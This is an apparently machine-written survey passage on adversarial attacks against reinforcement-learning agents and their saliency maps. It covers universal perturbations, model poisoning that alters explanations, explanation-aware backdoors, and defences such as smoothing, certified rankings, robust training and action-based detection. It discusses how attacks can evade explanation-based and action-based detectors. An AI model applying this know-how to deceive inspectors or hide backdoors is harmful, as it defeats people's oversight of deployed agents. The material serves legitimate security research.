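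A further variant uses the scores of only the few most important features and sets the others to zero. Zhang and colleagues' theory gives those other features no weight, but the printed formula gives a score of zero a positive weight, which is larger than the weight it gives a negative score. The formula therefore concentrates the perturbation less than the theory suggests.

### Limits on changing network traffic

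An attacker cannot choose the 76 features freely, because they must describe a real connection. Zhang and colleagues let the attacker directly change only five: the number of packets in each direction, the total size of the packets in each direction, and the duration of the flow. The attack uses simple formulas to recalculate eight others from these five, such as packets per second and average packet size, and leaves the rest fixed.

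These rules also mean that the perturbation cannot be identical for every flow. Adding ten packets raises the rate of a one-second flow by ten packets per second, but raises the rate of a ten-second flow by only one. If the eight related features are correct for each flow, only the changes to the five basic features are universal.

The method recalculates related features and then scales the perturbation to fit the budget, which can make the features inconsistent again. Suppose a flow has 10 packets in one second, and the attack adds 10 packets and three seconds. The new flow has 20 packets in four seconds, or 5 per second. Halving all the changes gives 15 packets in 2.5 seconds, which is 6 per second, but sets the rate feature to 7.5. No real connection could have that combination of values. The experiments altered recorded features offline, so they do not show that the attacker could send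 the corresponding traffic.

### How much the explanations helped

Zhang and colleagues measured the false-negative rate, the share of malicious flows that the detector labels as benign. Without the explanation step, their universal attack produced a rate of about 0.2 with a budget of 0.04 and 0.72 with a budget of 0.09, where the budget limits the Euclidean length of the change across all features.

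The explanation step made the attack about 10% more effective at budgets from 0.04 to 0.07. It helped little between 0.07 and 0.10, where only the version that used the top three features gained, by about 5% at a budget of around 0.075. It helped again at larger budgets, where the top-three version did best overall. Still, most of the attack's effect came from the underlying universal attack. Part of the explanation step's advantage is also built into the method, because the algorithm calculates the false-negative rate on the training data with and without the step and keeps whichever perturbation does better. The step can therefore never make the attack worse on those data.

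The universal attack also worked to some extent on detectors other than the one used to create it, including some with a different architecture or training method. Zhang and colleagues call this transfer "decent", though they tested it for the version without explanations.

Using explanations in this way may make an attack easier to detect with a saliency map, because it places the largest changes on features that the map already ranks highly. Detection depends on what the inspector expects to see. Someone checking whether a suspicious corner of a game frame had influenced an agent would notice if the map highlighted that corner. But an analyst used to seeing packet counts at the top of the map might find nothing unusual when an attacker alters them. Zhang and colleagues tested neither possibility.

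### Using explanations to choose the moment

Explanations can also reduce the number of steps an attacker has to perturb. For example, Cheng and colleagues' survey includes attacks that forced bad actions at important moments, or struck at only 10% of the steps.

Forcing an action requires more access than changing an observation, because the attacker has to control what the agent does. A perturbed observation may not change the action, so if a universal perturbation worked on 60% of the chosen frames, attacking 100 important steps would produce only about 60 wrong actions. The attacker would also have to prepare the explanation, which takes records of many episodes and their rewards, or a simulator to generate them.

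## Altering the model instead of its observations

An attacker can also mislead explanations by changing the agent's parameters once, before anyone uses it. The agent then receives unaltered observations, and the attacker does not need to intervene while it plays. Huai and colleagues present such an attack alongside their universal attack and call it MPDRLI, for "model poisoning attack against DRL interpretations".

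The attack targets users who download a trained agent from an online repository because they cannot afford to train their own. The attacker retrains an agent to produce misleading saliency maps, then offers it while posing as an ordinary provider. Users will probably check the agent's score before relying on it, so it must still play well after retraining.

### Retraining an agent to change its maps

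Poisoning usually means slipping bad examples into the training data. Here the attacker starts from a finished DQN agent with parameters $\Theta^*$ and never needs the data that produced it. Running the agent yields a substitute set of states, actions and rewards. For each recorded state $s_t$, the attacker notes the $k$ pixels with the highest saliency under the original agent, a set $p_t$, and then looks for new parameters $\tilde\Theta$ that solve

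$$\min_{\tilde\Theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\tilde\Theta^-) - Q(s,a;\tilde\Theta)\big)^2\Big] + \frac{\lambda_3}{T+1}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\sum_{j \in p_t}\exp\big(I_j(s_t,a_t;\tilde\Theta)\big)$$

The first term is the Bellman loss, the ordinary training loss of a DQN, in which $\tilde\Theta^-$ are the parameters of the older, frozen copy. It keeps the Q-values accurate, which preserves the agent's skill. The second term penalizes saliency on the pixels that used to matter most, where $I_j$ is the score of pixel $j$ (the printed formula omits the index). Training starts at $\Theta^*$, and $\lambda_3$ balances the two terms.

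ReLU is less of an obstacle to attacks on the model than to attacks on observations. If $Q = w^\top s$, the gradient map is $w$, so an attacker can alter it by changing the weights but not by changing the frame.

When the map keeps the sign of the gradient, this penalty rewards strongly negative scores, a weakness it shares with the saliency term in the universal attack. A pixel whose score goes from 2 to −2 also falls from near the top of the ranking to near the bottom, although the agent relies on it as much as before.

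### An overlap no better than chance

Huai and colleagues tested the attack on DQN agents with gradient saliency, $\lambda_3 = 1$ and $k = 706$. In Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders, the poisoned agent's reward stayed close to that of an unpoisoned one, according to their curves. (The introduction also promises a theoretical limit on the loss of performance, but both theorems in the paper concern perturbed observations, so the curves are the only evidence.)

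To measure the change in the maps, they let the original agent play a game, took up to 99 of its state-action pairs, and compared the 706 most salient pixels under the original and poisoned agents. In Pong, the top-k overlap was only around 0.10. They repeated the test with $k = 1{,}058$, or 15% of the pixels, and reached the same conclusion, but did not state a figure in the text.

This is the chance level for the top tenth of a map, since two unrelated maps share about 71 of their 706 top pixels. The poisoned agent's map is therefore about as unlike the original as a random map would be. With $k = 1{,}058$, the chance level rises to 0.15.

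The penalty pushes down the pixels that used to rank highest, so a fully successful attack would have brought the overlap close to zero. The actual overlap of 0.10 is at chance level. This is a large change, but it suggests that the attack scrambled the ranking rather than systematically hiding the old top pixels.

Ordinary training might also scramble the gradient map. Gradient maps are unstable, and in the experiments of Ghorbani and colleagues on image classifiers, small random noise displaced most of the top pixels. Huai and colleagues do not report the overlap between two honestly trained Pong agents, or between an agent and a copy of it after more training without the penalty. The second comparison is more important because only the penalty changes: the attacker sets $\lambda_3 = 0$ and retrains for equally long. If the overlap were then 0.80, the penalty would clearly be responsible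 for the drop to 0.10, but if it were 0.15, the attack would have added almost nothing to the effect of ordinary retraining.

They also leave out how often the original and poisoned agents would choose the same action in the tested states. Two agents can play equally well and still choose different actions in many frames, and an accurate map for "up" may differ from one for "down".

### A false map or a different agent

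Even if the penalty caused the whole change, the new map could still be correct. Suppose the opponent's paddle in Pong always stays level with the ball. One agent could decide where to move by following the ball and another by following the opponent's paddle, and both would play identically. Retraining that switched an agent from following the ball to following the paddle would produce a completely different map, which would correctly show what the agent now uses. The Bellman loss permits this because it depends on the accuracy of the Q-values, not on which pixels the agent uses to compute them.

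Alternatively, the agent might still follow the ball, but with Q-values that stay flat for small changes in the ball's brightness and jump for large ones. The gradient map would then deceive as the attacker intends, leaving the ball dark even though the agent could not play without it.

To tell these cases apart, one can remove pixels and measure how much the poisoned agent's performance falls. Cheng and colleagues describe this as a common test of explanations of agents. Removing the features an explanation marks as critical should lower performance substantially, while removing the unimportant ones should hardly change it. Here the test should compare removing the pixels marked by the original map, those marked by the new map, and a random selection.

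| Removal that harms the poisoned agent most | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The 706 top pixels of the old map | The agent still relies on them, and the new map is misleading |
| The 706 top pixels of the new map | The agent now relies on different pixels, and the new map is faithful |
| Neither, compared with 706 random pixels | Neither map says much about the poisoned agent |

In the second case, the user would have a correct explanation of the agent they downloaded. The explanation would be wrong only as an account of the original agent, which the user may never have seen. Huai and colleagues did not run such a test, so their results do not show whether the poisoned agent's maps are false.

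### The same attack on image classifiers

*Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (Heo, Joo and Moon, 2019) had already attacked image classifiers in much the same way. Huai and colleagues nonetheless write that no existing work had studied how vulnerable interpretation methods are to model poisoning. Heo, Joo and Moon's motivating example is a developer whose income-prediction model relies on race. The developer leaves the bias in place and fine-tunes the model so that a regulator's saliency map no longer shows it.

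Heo and colleagues also add a penalty to the ordinary training loss. Their "Top-k fooling" penalty sums the absolute saliency of the pixels that originally ranked highest. It closely resembles the penalty in MPDRLI, but using absolute values avoids the problem with signs. Other versions move the map's centre of mass or make the map highlight the border of every image. The table shows results for Top-k fooling against Grad-CAM. An altered map counts as a success if the saliency left on the original top pixels is below a threshold the researchers chose.

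| Classifier | Maps successfully altered | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 96.0% | 72.4% | 72.1% |
| ResNet50 | 99.9% | 76.1% | 74.7% |
| DenseNet121 | 98.3% | 74.4% | 73.1% |

The success rates come from 10,000 ImageNet images and the accuracies from the full validation set. Across all versions of the attack, accuracy fell by 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points. Producing a specific false explanation was harder. On images with both an elephant and a fire engine, the researchers tried to swap the maps for the two classes. When they attacked a method that passes relevance backwards through the layers, the swap worked on about 95% of images for VGG19 and on none for DenseNet121.

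Unlike Huai and colleagues, they tested whether the model's reasoning had changed. They took the DenseNet121 altered by Top-k fooling and disturbed parts of each image in three orders: most salient first according to the old map, most salient first according to the new map, and random. Following the old map harmed the altered classifier almost exactly as much as it harmed the original. Following the new map did less harm than disturbing parts at random. The altered classifier therefore still relied on much the same parts of the image, and its new map highlighted parts that mattered less than average.

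This is good evidence that retraining can produce a false map, but it comes from Grad-CAM on an image classifier. Grad-CAM scores coarse regions, whereas Huai and colleagues used a gradient for every pixel. A classifier also has fixed labels to reproduce, while a retrained agent can gradually come to play differently and still earn the same score.

### Backdoors that change the map on cue

An agent poisoned with MPDRLI always shows altered maps, so anyone who remembers the original maps could become suspicious. A backdoor, which is a hidden response that the attacker trains into a model, avoids this by staying inactive until the input contains a particular pattern called the trigger.

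Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2023), in *Disguising Attacks with Explanation-Aware Backdoors*, built backdoors that control a classifier's saliency map as well as its label. They fine-tune a trained classifier on a mixture of clean images and images with the trigger, using the loss

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{CE} + \lambda\, \text{dsim}\big(h(x;\theta),\, r_x\big)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ is the usual classification loss and dsim measures how far the map $h$ is from a target map $r_x$. For clean images, the target is always the original classifier's map. For images with the trigger, it depends on the attack:

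- A fooling attack keeps the correct label and makes the map show a fixed picture, such as a square.
- A red-herring attack changes the label and draws the map towards something irrelevant.
- A full disguise changes the label and keeps the map that the image would have had without the trigger.

The experiments used CIFAR-10 images and a small classifier with 91.9% accuracy. The trigger was a 4 × 4 pixel square covering 1.6% of the image. With the full disguise, the trigger produced the attacker's label at least 99.8% of the time, and accuracy on clean images stayed between 90.9% and 91.9%.

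The disguise also defeated two defences that use saliency maps to find triggers. SentiNet cuts out the most salient region and tests whether pasting it onto other images changes their labels. The overlap between that region and the trigger was 0.706 with an ordinary backdoor, but at most 0.009 with the disguised backdoors. Februus, which paints over the salient region instead, cut the success rate of an ordinary backdoor from 100% to 6.3%, but the disguised backdoors still succeeded at least 99.9% of the time.

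These results lack the ambiguity of MPDRLI because the few altered pixels must have caused the change of label, as with the hidden patches of Subramanya and colleagues.

Noppel and colleagues also link backdoors to universal perturbations, since both use one fixed pattern that works on many inputs. But an attacker who cannot change the model has to search for a pattern it is already sensitive to, whereas a backdoor attacker picks the pattern first and trains the model to respond to it. A backdoor trigger can therefore be small and simple, and it does not need to satisfy two conflicting aims on a model that somebody else trained.

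### Backdoors in agents

Backdoors also work on reinforcement learning agents. *BehaviorGuard* (2026) defines a backdoored policy as one that behaves like a clean policy on ordinary inputs and shifts towards the attacker's chosen behaviour when the trigger appears. Its examples of triggers include a 3 × 3 patch in the upper left corner of the frame and a sequence of actions over four time steps. A saliency map of a single frame could at best reveal the first kind.

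An attacker may not need to retrain the agent. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) describes editing the weights of a trained agent instead. The attacker changes the first layer, strengthens the trigger's signal from layer to layer, and adjusts the output to favour the target action and suppress the others. Under certain assumptions, smaller weights along this path make the change in the agent's performance on clean frames harder to detect statistically. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) lists an attack of this kind that needs no data, whereas MPDRLI needs recorded play.

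These attacks target the agent's behaviour, but defenders can use explanations to remove them. According to *TrojanWorld* (2026), a defence called SHINE uses explanations of the policy to identify the features that form the trigger, then retrains the agent to rely on them less. If an attacker had trained the agent to keep the trigger out of its explanations, SHINE might retrain it to ignore harmless features and leave the backdoor in place. SentiNet and Februus failed in a similar way on classifiers, but SHINE might not, since it may use a different kind of explanation from the one the attacker prepared for.

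### Access, persistence and detection

| | Universal perturbation | Poisoned agent | Explanation-aware backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access before use | Read the parameters | Replace the parameters | Replace the parameters |
| Access during use | Alter frames | None | Add the trigger to the input |
| Inputs with misleading maps | Those the attacker alters | Potentially all | Those with the trigger |
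| Duration | While the attacker can alter frames | While the altered model stays in use | While the altered model stays in use |
| Useful evidence for an inspector | The unaltered frames | The original model or its maps | The original model, or an input with the trigger |

An attacker needs more access to replace a model than to read it, but needs that access only once, and many users can download the same altered agent. A user who fine-tunes the agent for a new task might undo the attack by accident. Huai and colleagues do not report whether their altered maps survive further training. Heo and colleagues added random noise to the weights of a manipulated classifier and found that its maps stayed manipulated as its accuracy declined, but random noise is a weaker test than fine-tuning.

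Comparing the observations the environment sent with those the agent received would expose a universal perturbation but not a poisoned agent. The simplest check for a poisoned agent is to compare the downloaded file with one from a trusted source, which fails if the attacker is the original publisher. Comparing weights might also help distinguish an attack from harmless fine-tuning. Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2022) observed in *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning*, an earlier version of their work, that their backdoors changed the parameters considerably more than ordinary backdoors did, though they did not think this guaranteed detection.

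An inspector who doesn't have the original model can try a second kind of saliency map. Noppel and colleagues trained a backdoor to make Grad-CAM show a square, but its effect on gradient maps was far from that target, with a mean squared error of 2.3 compared with 0.04 for Grad-CAM. However, they could also train a single backdoor against three kinds of map. Hegde, Noppel and Wressnegger (2024), in *Model-Manipulation Attacks Against Black-Box Explanations*, showed that altering a model can also mislead explanation methods that use only its outputs.

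## Defending the explanation and the agent

Most defences of saliency maps try to make them stable, so that a small change to the input causes only a small change to the map. Researchers have tested these defences mainly on classifiers and against attacks that target only the explanation. Defences of agents instead try to keep perturbations from changing the agent's action, or to detect an attack in progress.

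### Smoothing the map

Dombrowski and colleagues proved that the amount a gradient map can change grows with β, which sets how sharply a softplus unit bends. Their defence, β-smoothing, keeps the ReLU network for predictions but computes the map from a copy with softplus units and a small β. Values around 1 worked well. On manipulated images, lowering β restored the original map for all six saliency methods they studied.

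SmoothGrad's average over $N$ noisy copies of the input has a similar effect:

$$h(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla g(x-\epsilon_i)$$

For a single ReLU unit with weights of length 1, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that averaging SmoothGrad over infinitely many noisy copies of the input gives exactly the softplus gradient, provided the noise follows a particular bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of about $1.7/\beta$. A smaller β therefore acts like more noise. In deeper networks, SmoothGrad and β-smoothing only produce similar-looking maps. SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50 forward and backward passes, while β-smoothing needs one.

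An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed map directly. Smoothing makes this easier in one respect, because it provides the second derivatives that ReLU networks lack. Dombrowski and colleagues ran 100 targeted attacks on each kind of map and found that smoothing made the attack harder but not impossible. The smoothed maps ended up further from the attacker's chosen picture, even though the attacks changed the images as much or more.

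A later paper from the same group, *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020), proposes using smoother units in the network itself. The first derivative of softplus never exceeds 1 and its second never exceeds $\beta/4$, so a small β lowers the limit on how fast the gradient can change. This holds only if the weights stay the same size. Since

$$\text{softplus}_\beta(2z) = 2\,\text{softplus}_{2\beta}(z)$$

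a network that doubles the weights going into a unit bends as sharply as if β had doubled. Training could therefore undo the smoothing unless something else, such as a penalty on large weights, holds it back.

Smoothing also makes the map less exact. At (5, 4), the function $\max(x_1, x_2)$ depends only on $x_1$, so its gradient is (1, 0). The smoothed version with β = 1 has the gradient (0.73, 0.27), so the map assigns 27% of the credit to $x_2$, which does not affect the original function there.

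### Certifying how many pixels stay on top

A limit on curvature does not tell an inspector how many of the highlighted pixels would survive an attack. Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, calculate a guaranteed minimum. They scale the scores in each map to lie between 0 and 1, then average the maps over copies of the image with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. Let $h_{[i]}$ be the $i$-th largest averaged score. If

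$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(h_{[i]}) - \frac{2\rho}{\sigma}\right) \geq h_{[2K-i]}$$

then at least $i$ of the top $K$ pixels stay in the top $K$ under any perturbation with a Euclidean length of at most ρ. Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$.

For example, with $K = 10$ and $i = 8$, the condition compares the 8th and 12th scores. If fewer than eight of the original top ten pixels stayed in the top ten, at least three other pixels would have to take the open places. At least one of these would have originally ranked 13th or lower and would now score higher than one of the original top eight, which the condition rules out.

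In practice, the defender can average over only a limited number of noisy copies, $q$, and has to allow for a sampling error. For an image with $n$ values and a confidence level $p$, this error is

$$c = \sqrt{\frac{\ln\big(2n/(1-p)\big)}{2q}}$$

With 50 copies of an ImageNet picture and 95% confidence, $c$ is 0.395, and two scores must differ by at least 0.79 for the method to guarantee their order. Levine and colleagues therefore used 8,192 copies, which reduced $c$ to 0.031. If σ is ten times ρ, a pixel with an average score of 0.9 is then guaranteed, with 95% confidence, to stay above any pixel that scored below about 0.79.

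Even with 8,192 noisy copies, the certificate for ordinary SmoothGrad guaranteed almost nothing. Levine and colleagues obtained useful guarantees with Sparsified SmoothGrad, which sets the highest scores in each noisy copy to 1 and the rest to 0 before averaging. A pixel's final score is the share of noisy copies in which it had one of the highest scores.

However, the certified perturbations are very small. The ImageNet results are for ρ = 0.03, which is enough to change a single pixel by about 8 of 255 brightness levels. Changing every pixel of an 84 × 84 frame by 0.01 gives a perturbation 28 times as long, and the 20 × 20 Pong patch of Huai and colleagues is 80 times as long if the attacker adds it to the frame. Keeping σ at ten times the length of that patch would require noise with a standard deviation of 24 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which would completely hide the game.

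The method also requires a lot of computation. At 1.3 milliseconds per gradient, roughly the time a one-step attack needs on a Pong agent, the 8,192 gradients for one map take more than 10 seconds. Certifying the maps of a 1,000-step episode one gradient at a time would take about three hours, so the method is better suited to investigating an episode afterwards than to live monitoring.

When Levine and colleagues attacked the maps of a CIFAR-10 classifier directly, a differentiable version of their method kept much more overlap than SmoothGrad, but no more than averaging the squared gradients, a simpler method without a useful certificate. They also found that training a classifier to resist ordinary adversarial images hardly stabilised its maps. On MNIST's handwritten digits, the top quarter of pixels before and after an attack on the map overlapped by 58.5% for a classifier trained this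 way, compared with 57.3% for an ordinary one. Training against attacks on the map raised the overlap above 80%, but without a guarantee.

### Training for stable rankings

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, train the model so that its most important features keep their rank. If $I_i(x)$ is the importance of feature $i$, the gap between two features is

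$$h(x,i,j) = I_i(x) - I_j(x)$$

An attacker who wants to swap the two features has to make a positive gap negative. This is difficult if the gap is large to begin with or changes slowly as the input changes. Chen and colleagues define the "thickness" of a ranking, Θ, as the average gap along straight lines from $x$ to perturbed inputs nearby. Their lower bound is

$$\Theta \geq h(x,i,j) - \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\|H_i(x)-H_j(x)\|$$

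where ε is the largest permitted Euclidean length of the perturbation and $H_i$ is the gradient of feature $i$'s importance.

This bound does not guarantee that the ranking survives, although the paper's title calls the method provable. The average gap can be positive even when the gap at the end of the line is negative. For example, if the gap falls steadily from 0.07 to −0.03, its average is 0.02, but the features have swapped places. The bound also uses second derivatives only at $x$, so it can fail at the kinks of a ReLU network. For the max function at (1.01, 1.00), the second derivatives are zero and the bound gives an average gap of at least 1, although moving to (1.00, 1.01) reverses the ranking.

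The bound does suggest a training method, which Chen and colleagues call R2ET. For the top $k$ features, it minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{cls} - \lambda_1 \sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{j=k+1}^{n} h(x,i,j) + \lambda_2\|H(x)\|$$

In R2ET's training objective, the first term is the usual classification loss, the second widens the gaps between top features and the rest, and the third reduces curvature. Adversarial training has to compute a new attack for each training example, which often takes many steps. R2ET avoids this by using derivatives at the original example.

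The table shows the percentage of top features that stayed in the top group under an attack designed to change their ranking. Bank and COMPAS contain tables of personal records, MNIST and CIFAR-10 contain images, and ADHD contains graphs. The top group is the 8 highest-ranked features for Bank and COMPAS and the 50 highest-ranked for the others.

| Training method | Bank | COMPAS | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ADHD |
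|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.0 | 84.2 | 59.0 | 66.5 | 45.5 |
| Softplus units | 95.4 | 99.5 | 62.9 | 67.2 | 42.5 |
| Curvature penalty only | 78.4 | 82.6 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 58.2 |
| Adversarial training | 80.0 | 84.2 | 56.0 | 61.6 | 59.4 |
| R2ET, gaps only | 100.0 | 91.0 | 82.8 | 67.3 | 60.7 |
| Full R2ET | 80.4 | 92.0 | 85.7 | 75.0 | 71.6 |

Full R2ET has a clear advantage on ADHD, but on the two image datasets it does about as well as a curvature penalty alone. Softplus units do best on COMPAS. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that R2ET does not always perform best, and they attribute this to the fact that it does not maximize thickness directly. The comparison with adversarial training favors R2ET, because they used a fast version of adversarial training that computes each attack in a single step.

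In their tests on ADHD, an attack that maximized the overall distance between the maps left 81.1% of the ordinary model's top features in place, while the ranking attack left 45.5%. A defence tested only against the distance attack would therefore look far stronger than it is.

To use R2ET on an agent, a developer would replace the classification loss with a reinforcement learning loss and retrain. The resulting objective would resemble the one in Huai and colleagues' poisoning attack, so the developer would have to check that the pixels highlighted in the retrained agent's maps matter to its decisions. Chen and colleagues checked this for their own models and report that the maps were faithful.

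### A stable map can hide the cause

A method that produced the same map for every frame would achieve perfect top-k overlap without explaining anything. Stability helps against an explanation-only attack, but in a joint attack the attacker also wants the map to stay unchanged.

Levine and colleagues' certificate applies whether or not the perturbation changes the output. Suppose it guarantees that at least 600 of the 640 most salient pixels in an 80 × 80 Pong frame will stay in the top 640, and that none of the original 640 is in the top-left corner. An attacker adds a 20 × 20 patch there, within the certified limit, and makes the agent move the paddle the wrong way. At most 40 of the patch's 400 pixels can enter the top 640, so the certificate guarantees that at least 90% of the patch that caused the mistake will stay out of the highlighted area.

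A defense against this attack needs a map that changes when the cause of the action changes. Neither smoothing nor certified overlap provides that. It may be better to prevent the wrong action, because the attacker would then have nothing to hide.

### Training the agent to withstand perturbations

The simplest way to make an agent robust is to include perturbed observations in its training. According to *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, earlier work found that this can make training unstable, lower the agent's performance and still fail against strong attacks. Zhang, Chen and colleagues, who introduced the state-adversarial decision process, instead add a penalty to the training loss. In outline, the agent minimizes

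$$\mathcal{L}_{RL} + \kappa \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon} D\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s),\, \pi(\cdot \mid s+\delta)\big)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{RL}$ is the ordinary loss, $D$ measures how much the policy's output changes, and κ sets the weight of the penalty. The agent learns to respond similarly to every frame within the budget.

The real-time study tested this method and another defence, Visual Foresight, on DQN agents. Visual Foresight predicts the current frame from the previous three frames and the agent's actions. If the agent's Q-values for the predicted and received frames differ by more than a threshold, Visual Foresight flags an attack and uses the action chosen for the predicted frame. The table gives average scores under two universal attacks, UAP-O and OSFW(U).

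| Game and budget | UAP-O, no defence | UAP-O, Visual Foresight | UAP-O, robust training | OSFW(U), Visual Foresight | OSFW(U), robust training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, 0.01 | −19.8 | 0.4 | 21.0 | −21.0 | 21.0 |
| Pong, 0.02 | −20.0 | 5.3 | −20.6 | −20.5 | −21.0 |
| Pong, 0.05 | −20.0 | −14.1 | −20.6 | −21.0 | −21.0 |
| Freeway, 0.01 | 4.0 | 25.8 | 30.0 | 20.9 | 30.0 |
| Freeway, 0.02 | 0.8 | 25.6 | 29.4 | 4.4 | 30.0 |
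| Freeway, 0.05 | 2.2 | 23.9 | 21.1 | 0.0 | 21.1 |

The robustly trained Pong agent played perfectly at a budget of 0.01 and lost almost every point at 0.02. Its developers had trained it with a budget of 1/255, or about 0.004, because larger values led to poor performance. Without an attack, robust training did not lower the Pong agent's score, but it lowered the Freeway agent's score from 34 to 30.

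Visual Foresight completely restored the Pong score against FGSM, which computes a new perturbation for every state, but not against any of the universal attacks. This may be because a universal perturbation also appears in the earlier frames, so the predictor could carry it into its prediction. The predicted and received frames would then mislead the agent in the same way. The study does not test this hypothesis.

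Robust training may also help least at the steps Huai and colleagues attack, because their low-variance rule favours steps where the actions have similar Q-values. If two actions have Q-values of 1.01 and 1.00, a perturbation that raises the second by 0.02 changes the agent's choice. The same perturbation would not change the choice if the Q-values were 2 and 0.

### Detecting an attack from the agent's actions

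*Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* also introduces a detector, AD³ (Action Distribution Divergence Detector), which examines only the agent's sequence of actions, not the frames. In normal play, an agent's last action helps predict its next one. For example, a Pong agent moving up often keeps moving up. An attack can disrupt these patterns.

AD³ first records 12 clean episodes and estimates the probability of each action given the one before. It then uses another 24 clean episodes to see how far a normal episode departs from this profile, and sets a threshold accordingly. During play, it builds the same table for the current episode and measures its distance from the profile with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

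$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The divergence is zero if the distributions $P$ and $Q$ are identical. In Pong, AD³ ignores the first 400 steps, when the estimates are still unstable, and raises an alarm if the divergence exceeds the threshold by a set margin over a window of 200 steps.

The study tested AD³ on three agents per game against five attacks with a budget of 0.01. Recall is the share of attacked episodes that AD³ detected, and precision is the share of alarms that were correct. In Pong, both were 1.0 in every test. In Freeway, precision was always 1.0, but recall fell to 0.8 for FGSM on the DQN agent, and to 0.5 and 0.6 for OSFW and OSFW(U) on the PPO agent. Detection was harder in Breakout because an attacked agent can lose within 112 steps, before AD³ has enough actions to analyze. For the DQN agent in Breakout, precision was 0.7 for four of the attacks,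 and both precision and recall were only 0.2 for OSFW(U). These results contradict the abstract's claim that AD³ detects all known adversarial perturbations against such agents.

The study gives no false-alarm rate, the share of clean episodes that trigger an alarm. If it used equal numbers of clean and attacked episodes, a precision of 0.7 with perfect recall would mean false alarms in about 43% of clean episodes. The perfect precision in Pong is weaker evidence than it seems. For example, a detector with a 26% false-alarm rate would still have a 5% chance of giving no false alarms in ten clean episodes. The researchers also chose the detector's settings by searching for the best results and mention no separate test set, so the detector could perform worse on new episodes.

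False alarms would matter even more in practice, where attacks are presumably rare. If one episode in a hundred is under attack, and AD³ detects every attack but also raises an alarm in 5% of clean episodes, about five out of six alarms will be false.

### Would an attack on 10% of steps show up?

Huai and colleagues perturb only 10% of steps. The study of AD³ did not test such an attack, but its results suggest that the detector would often miss it. AD³ performed poorly when an attack changed few actions, in some Freeway episodes only 20% to 30% of them. An attack on 10% of steps would change even fewer, at most 10%, if the agent acts on one frame at a time and has no memory.

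The signal is much fainter when the attacker targets only some steps. Suppose an agent normally repeats its previous action 90% of the time, and an attack on every step lowers this to 50%. The KL divergence from the normal profile is then about 0.51. If the attacker instead targets 10% of steps, spaced far enough apart, each attacked step affects two pairs of consecutive actions, so the attacks together affect 20% of all pairs. If the agent repeats its action in half of those pairs, the overall rate falls only to 82%. The divergence is then about 0.03, roughly a seventeenth as large and within what a clean episode could easily show.

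Some features of the attack could make it easier to detect. A universal perturbation often pushes an agent towards the same wrong action. If the agent normally takes that action very rarely, even a few occurrences increase the divergence sharply. The attack could also affect up to 40% of the agent's decisions if the agent has a sliding window of four frames.

The paper points out that attacking less often also makes an attack less effective. That deters an attacker who wants to ruin the agent's score, but Huai and colleagues' attacker wants to leave the score unchanged.

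Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), a different group from the others led by a Zhang, measured how attack frequency affects the return in *ARB4WM*. Their benchmark covers four Dreamer-family agents, which learn an internal model of their environment and use it to predict the results of their actions. The attacks compute a new perturbation for every attacked frame. The table gives results for R2-Dreamer on four simulated control tasks, averaged over budgets up to 0.12 and over five kinds of attack. A score of 1 is the highest possible return.

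| Frames attacked | Normalized return |
|---|---|
| All | 0.52 |
| Every second frame | 0.74 |
| Every fourth frame | 0.93 |
| Every sixth frame | 0.95 |

Random noise on every sixth frame gave 0.96, so at this frequency the deliberate attacks did almost no more damage than noise. Someone monitoring only the return could easily miss the attacks, even though they were not timed to avoid important steps.

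### Saliency maps as detectors

A saliency map could reveal an attack if perturbed frames produce unusual maps. Ning, Dai and colleagues found that ordinary universal perturbations changed the saliency maps of image classifiers, but they could compare each map with the clean one. A detector would not have the clean map, so it would have to judge each map on its own or compare it with maps from normal play.

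The evidence from agents in *ARB4WM* comes from a single frame, the 20th in a task where a simulated arm reaches for a target. The researchers covered small areas of the frame and measured how much the agent's average action changed. They did this for the clean frame and for versions perturbed with a budget of 0.06.

| Agent | Saliency on target, clean | Saliency on target, attacked | Distance of map's centre from target, clean | Distance, attacked |
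|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2-Dreamer | 3.0% | 1.8% | 12.2 | 14.1 |
| Dreamer | 3.4% | 2.1% | 15.3 | 14.3 |
| Dreamer-InfoNCE | 3.5% | 2.5% | 14.6 | 13.4 |
| Dreamer-Pro | 3.7% | 2.8% | 10.9 | 13.7 |

The target's share of the saliency fell by between 24% and 40% in all four agents. But the map's centre of mass moved away from the target in two agents and towards it in the other two, and the map's spread barely changed. A detector based on the target's share would work only if this share varied less between clean frames than between the clean and attacked versions of the same frame, and one frame is not enough to test this. The researchers treat the analysis as complementary evidence.

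None of these attacks was designed to control the map, whereas a joint attack is designed to remove the signal such a detector would use. But Ning and colleagues' joint attack often brought the map only slightly closer to the clean one, so a threshold chosen to catch ordinary perturbations might still catch some joint ones.

The defender may have an advantage because they can choose the kind of map after the attacker has fixed the perturbation. In the ADV² experiments, images designed to fool one kind of map often stood out on another. An attacker who computes a new perturbation for each input could adapt if they learned the defender's choice, but a universal perturbation has to fool every map the defender might use. That should be harder, although the ADV² experiments did not use universal perturbations.

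### Finding a pattern that repeats

Comparing many frames might also expose a universal perturbation, because it repeats the same pattern, unlike a perturbation computed for each frame. This is an inference from how the attack works, and none of the defence studies discussed here tested it.

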